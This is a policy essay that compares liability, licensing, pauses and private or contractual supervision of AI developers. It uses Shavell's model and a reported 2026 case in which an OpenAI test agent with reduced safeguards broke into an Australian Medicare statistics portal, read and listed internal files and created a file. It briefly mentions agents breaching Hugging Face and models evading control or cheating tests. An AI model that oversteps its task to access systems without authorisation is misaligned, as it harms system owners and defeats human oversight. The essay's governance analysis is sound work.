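In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline in the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the agent tried and failed on 19 June to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to send the server instructions through a public page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal files, listed others and created a small test file.

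The breach did little harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The main burden fell on the officials who had to investigate and secure the portal.

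The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI noticed it up to 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The company took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

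OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company should have spoken up much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI had committed a crime. Australian law prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, but a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* said that an AI agent can't legally intend anything. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had the required intention or knowledge, which is very difficult when an agent does something nobody told it to do. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no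 formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

That month the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government plans a new AI safety regulator, compulsory incident reporting and possibly a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove intent, so the offence would work rather like negligence with criminal penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, OpenAI will probably escape any penalty.

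### What each instrument could have done in Australia

Services Australia could presumably have sued OpenAI without anyone's permission, but it had little to recover. OpenAI says it spends more than A$700,000 a day reviewing its agents' past behaviour. If Services Australia's investigation cost A$2 million, the damages would have equalled less than three days of that spending.

A victim also has to know about a break-in before suing over it. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the inquiry that Australian law left them to decide whether to report such incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. A company that feared lawsuits would have had good reason not to report them.

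A licence for releasing models would not have applied, because OpenAI was using this agent only internally. A regulator would have needed power over internal tests. It could then have required developers to test agents on computers with no internet connection, which Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, considers a simple precaution. It would have been less simple in this case, because the agent's task was to find information online and OpenAI would have had to build it a copy of the relevant websites.

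A reporting rule is easier to adopt, since both companies told the inquiry they would welcome one. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) suggests that the rule might resemble Australia's existing requirement to disclose intrusions within 72 hours. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. If it had been given 72 hours from that date to report it, the government would have heard 26 days earlier. Only closer monitoring of the tests, not a reporting rule, could have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

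The US government could make any Australian law harder to pass or enforce. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s has already angered the Trump administration, which might press for weaker AI rules too. Australia has some leverage, because OpenAI and Anthropic are awaiting permission for large data centres there.

A pause on training would not have stopped the agent, because OpenAI was testing a model it already had. Senator Mehreen Faruqi of the Greens called for a moratorium on new data centres until Australia had proper AI rules. That would not have stopped the agent either, since it didn't need a new data centre. The moratorium would be more useful as a threat, because it would delay data centres the companies want.

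### A training run that might go wrong

Suppose an American developer plans to start a training run in 90 days, and its researchers estimate a 2 per cent chance that the run will produce a system nobody can control. The developer has $200 billion and expects to earn $20 billion from the model.

Even if survivors were certain to sue and win, the developer would expect to lose only 2 per cent of $200 billion, or $4 billion, so it would go ahead. Opponents could ask a court to stop the run in advance, but a judge would have to accept, within 90 days, a prediction about a system that didn't yet exist.

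A licensing agency could stop the run if it already had power over training. A licence required only for release would come too late, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal did so during internal tests. The draft SAFE AI Act would cover internal work and add liability, but Congress hasn't passed it. Even if Congress passed a law tomorrow, the agency could take 240 days to complete the procedural steps for an important rule.

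A pause could be the quickest or the slowest of the three instruments, depending on whom it has to cover. The developer can cancel its own run in an afternoon. A federal emergency order, if a law allowed one, could stop every similar run in the United States. But the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives countries 120 days just to move their chips into declared facilities. Without a treaty, a Chinese developer six to 12 months behind might eventually attempt a similar run.

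| Case and instrument | Who must agree | Who must act | Who could defeat it from outside | Does it act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach, liability | Nobody | Services Australia, its lawyers and a court | A foreign developer with no assets in Australia | No, because the victim heard 83 days later |
| Medicare breach, licensing | The Australian parliament | A regulator with access to internal tests | The US government, or developers with no business in Australia | Only if the licence covers internal tests |
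| Medicare breach, pause | OpenAI, or the US Congress and president | Someone who can check that tests have stopped | Any developer still testing agents online | Only if it covers tests as well as training |
| Training run, liability | Nobody | Survivors and a working court | Any developer with too little to lose | No |
| Training run, licensing | The US Congress and president | An agency able to judge a model before it exists | Developers abroad | Only if the law is already in force |
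| Training run, pause | The developer for one run, or the US and China for a lasting halt | Company managers, or inspectors who track chips | A secret project, or a country outside the treaty | Yes for a company's decision, no for a treaty |

Liability needs nobody's agreement in either case, but it takes effect too late in both. Licensing could take effect in time, but only if officials can see what a company is doing before it releases a model. A pause that outsiders can trust also requires this visibility.

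### Shavell's case for using both

Liability and regulation have different strengths on Shavell's four considerations, so it seems natural to use both. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) works out when this is worth doing.

In the model, each firm knows how much harm its own accident would do. The regulator knows only how that harm varies across firms, so it must set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a firm of average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and riskier ones spend too little. Liability lets each firm match its spending to its own risk, but all of them will spend too little if victims might not sue or if the harm is more than a firm can pay.

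A firm that faces both spends whichever is larger, the standard s or the amount x that the threat of lawsuits would make it spend anyway:

care = max(s, x)

Suppose a regulator can't tell which of two firms is riskier. An accident would do $300 million of harm at the safer firm and $8 billion at the riskier one. Without precautions, each has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, and every $10 million spent on care halves that chance. Each firm has $6 billion, and victims sue successfully 60 per cent of the time. The last column below adds both firms' spending to the expected harm.

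| Policy | Safer firm spends | Riskier firm spends | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for society | $10 million | $60 million | $97.5 million |
| Lawsuits alone | $0 | $50 million | $105 million |
| Best single standard alone | $50 million | $50 million | $126 million |
| $10 million standard plus lawsuits | $10 million | $50 million | $100 million |

With lawsuits alone, the safer firm takes no precautions. It expects to pay $18 million in damages, and spending $10 million on precautions would save it only $9 million. A single standard solves that problem, but it has to be high because of the riskier firm, so the safer firm wastes about $40 million. With both instruments, the regulator can set a low standard for the safer firm and rely on lawsuits to keep the riskier firm's spending up.

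If each firm instead has only $500 million, the threat of lawsuits would lead the riskier firm to spend just $10 million on safety, even though an accident there would still do $8 billion of harm. The best policy is then a standard requiring $50 million of safety spending, and lawsuits add nothing to it.

Shavell's example follows the same pattern. Firms could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without liability requires each to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 per cent of the time, adding liability lets the regulator lower the standard to $70. If firms have $60,000 and victims sue half the time, adding liability leaves the best standard at $86.12.

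For harms like the Medicare breach, the model supports a modest standard backed by lawsuits. Compulsory reporting would be a useful part of that standard, because victims who learn about a break-in are more likely to sue. For the dangerous training run, the developer is in the position of the firms with $500 million, so preventing harm depends almost entirely on the standard. Unfortunately, a regulator also knows least about this case. Shavell assumes that it knows at least the average risk, but nobody knows that risk for training a frontier model.

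In an extended version of the model, the regulator also has an advantage, because part of the danger is common to all firms and only the regulator knows how large it is. If the danger is $20,000 above its lowest possible level, rather than the $10,000 firms expect on average, the best joint standard in Shavell's example rises from $70 to $81. If the danger is lower than firms feared, the best standard is zero, because liability already makes them careful enough. An AI agency that received incident reports from every developer might have this advantage, since each developer would know mainly about its own incidents.

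The model leaves out the cost of running each system, which Shavell thought would favour liability.

### Trading lawsuits for private oversight

In Shavell's model, a firm that meets the standard can still be sued. But under Ball's proposal, nobody could bring a tort claim against a developer over a customer's misuse of its models if a private certifier had confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care. Claims under consumer protection or civil rights law would remain.

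Whether this is a good exchange depends on how well the private bodies judge risk. In the example of the two firms with $6 billion each, assume that a certificate protects them from all lawsuits, which is more than Ball proposes. If any firm could get one by spending $10 million, the riskier firm would cut its spending from $50 million to $10 million, and the total cost would rise from $100 million to $435 million. But if the private body could tell the firms apart and required the safer one to spend $10 million and the riskier one $60 million, the total would be $97.5 million, the lowest possible.

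Ball hopes that competition will help private bodies find better methods than a government agency could. They could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, but also on leniency, since developers choose who oversees them. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but these need a government office able to recognise a lax certifier. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) support private governance but say that every serious version of it needs a competent and well-funded public overseer.

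The scheme lowers some coordination costs and moves others. Developers that dislike it can stay out, so they have less reason to fight the bill. A private body could also pass safety information between competitors, who Ball notes could break antitrust law by sharing it directly. But only a legislature can take away victims' right to sue, and lawyers who represent victims would probably object. Enforcement would move from injured people to the private bodies, and then to the officials who supervise them.

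The opt-in rule also attracts the wrong developers, because it appeals most to companies that lawsuits already influence. Suppose certification costs $30 million a year. A rich company that expects to pay $50 million a year in misuse claims would join. A startup with few assets might expect to pay only $5 million, however dangerous its model, so it would stay out.

The offer would have made no difference to claims over the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was running the agent and no customer had misused it. The private body might still have helped by examining how the company tested its agents.

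Australia is considering a similar exchange on a smaller scale. According to HeadTopics, companies that promptly report incidents will probably get some protection from penalties. This seems sensible as long as the protection applies to government penalties and doesn't reduce victims' compensation. A company would then have a reason to report a break-in that nobody else had noticed, and the report would help the victim bring a claim.

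### Supervision by contract

Developers could also accept a supervisor without waiting for legislation. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a team inside each frontier laboratory. The team would have an employee's access, money from a shared fund and the power to stop certain actions, which might include starting a training run above a computing threshold, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

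The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have access but no power to stop the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add that power through a contract. The supervisor would first raise a concern with a named senior manager, then with the board and finally with an independent body, with a time limit for each step. The person with the power to stop the work would not report to the chief executive.

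The stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, so the first to sign wouldn't have to slow down alone. If there were five laboratories and four signatures were enough, no single laboratory could hold out for special terms, as it could if all five had to sign. But a laboratory that didn't sign could keep racing. The contract would also pose some of the antitrust risk of the shared-auditor version of coordinated pausing.

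Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that a laboratory facing the loss of years of work could withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work somewhere the contract didn't reach. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could refuse to deal with laboratories that had no supervisor. Even so, they write that the contract "will hold the willing. It will not hold the unwilling." They therefore want legislation to follow.

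In the Medicare case, a supervisor could have objected to giving an agent with reduced safeguards unrestricted internet access. That would have been more useful than an emergency stop, since OpenAI didn't notice the breach for weeks. In the hypothetical case, a supervisor could refuse to let the training run begin, but that refusal might make the developer leave.

The proposal has a precedent in the clearing house that New York's banks ran before the United States had a central bank. It examined members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. Government supervision came later. However, one bank's failure could start a run on the others within days, which gave the banks an incentive to police each other that AI developers may lack.

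### What to adopt first

Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to start even before a contract exists, by publishing who can stop a project and how long they spend building and checking each model. Any laboratory can do this alone. They compared fifty older safeguards, from juries to car recalls, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This is encouraging, but a list of safeguards that survived leaves out small beginnings that led nowhere. (Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.)

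Winter and Bullock argue more broadly for starting with measures that are easy to agree on. They want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, pay for model evaluations and hire experts now, and to leave heavier regulation until the need is clear. A federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Such measures cost developers very little, and Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost unlimited public money on them.

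Their main argument is that hiring experts and setting up secure ways to test models can take years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will have to act without either. They also think that laws are hard to change once passed, which makes it risky to regulate a technology nobody understands yet. In April 2026 they judged that a treaty against frontier development had no realistic chance in the near future, but they still opposed one.

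The opposing worry is that a weak measure lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect the market to see their own first step as having dealt with it. There is some evidence for the worry in Europe, where opponents of a new AI liability law have already argued that the AI Act is enough.

Winter and Bullock also provide evidence against the order they propose. They point out that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, and argue that if it blocked state AI laws, it would be unlikely to pass much federal AI legislation soon afterwards. A weak safety law could have the same effect. If Congress returns to a subject only every five or ten years, passing a bill that requires only reports may use up its best chance to pass a licensing law.

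In Australia, by contrast, a modest first step gave stronger regulation something to build on. In late 2025 the government dropped earlier plans for compulsory safeguards on high-risk AI and relied on existing law, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. It set up an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million to monitor harms and give advice, but no legal powers. In July 2026 Albanese announced national AI standards, and four months later he promised a regulator that could impose serious penalties. The institute will test models as part of the new system. California similarly moved from published safety plans to Governor Newsom's proposal for emergency shutdowns.

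The weak measures didn't stop either government from proposing stronger ones, but they gave little protection. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia had an institute that could give advice but no rule requiring the company to report the breach. American drug law also became stronger in stages, and each major stage followed deaths or birth defects. Gradual reform works if the early accidents are small enough to survive, as the Medicare breach was, but the first serious accident from the hypothetical training run might leave nobody able to pass a better law.

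That case requires the power to stop the training run before harm occurs. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them against its opponents. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, in which they think officials misused powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime. They are right to worry, but hiring good experts won't stop a dangerous training run unless they have the authority to intervene.

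Conditional rules, also on their list, could help. A legislature can pass one now that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, Congress could require a licence for further training once independent tests found that a model could evade human control. People who think this will never happen would have less reason to oppose the rule, since they would expect it never to take effect. Developers would still fight over the wording of the test, and somebody would have to design one that a capable model couldn't cheat on. Evaluations and expert staff are therefore worth funding early, but the same bill should include the power to act on their findings.
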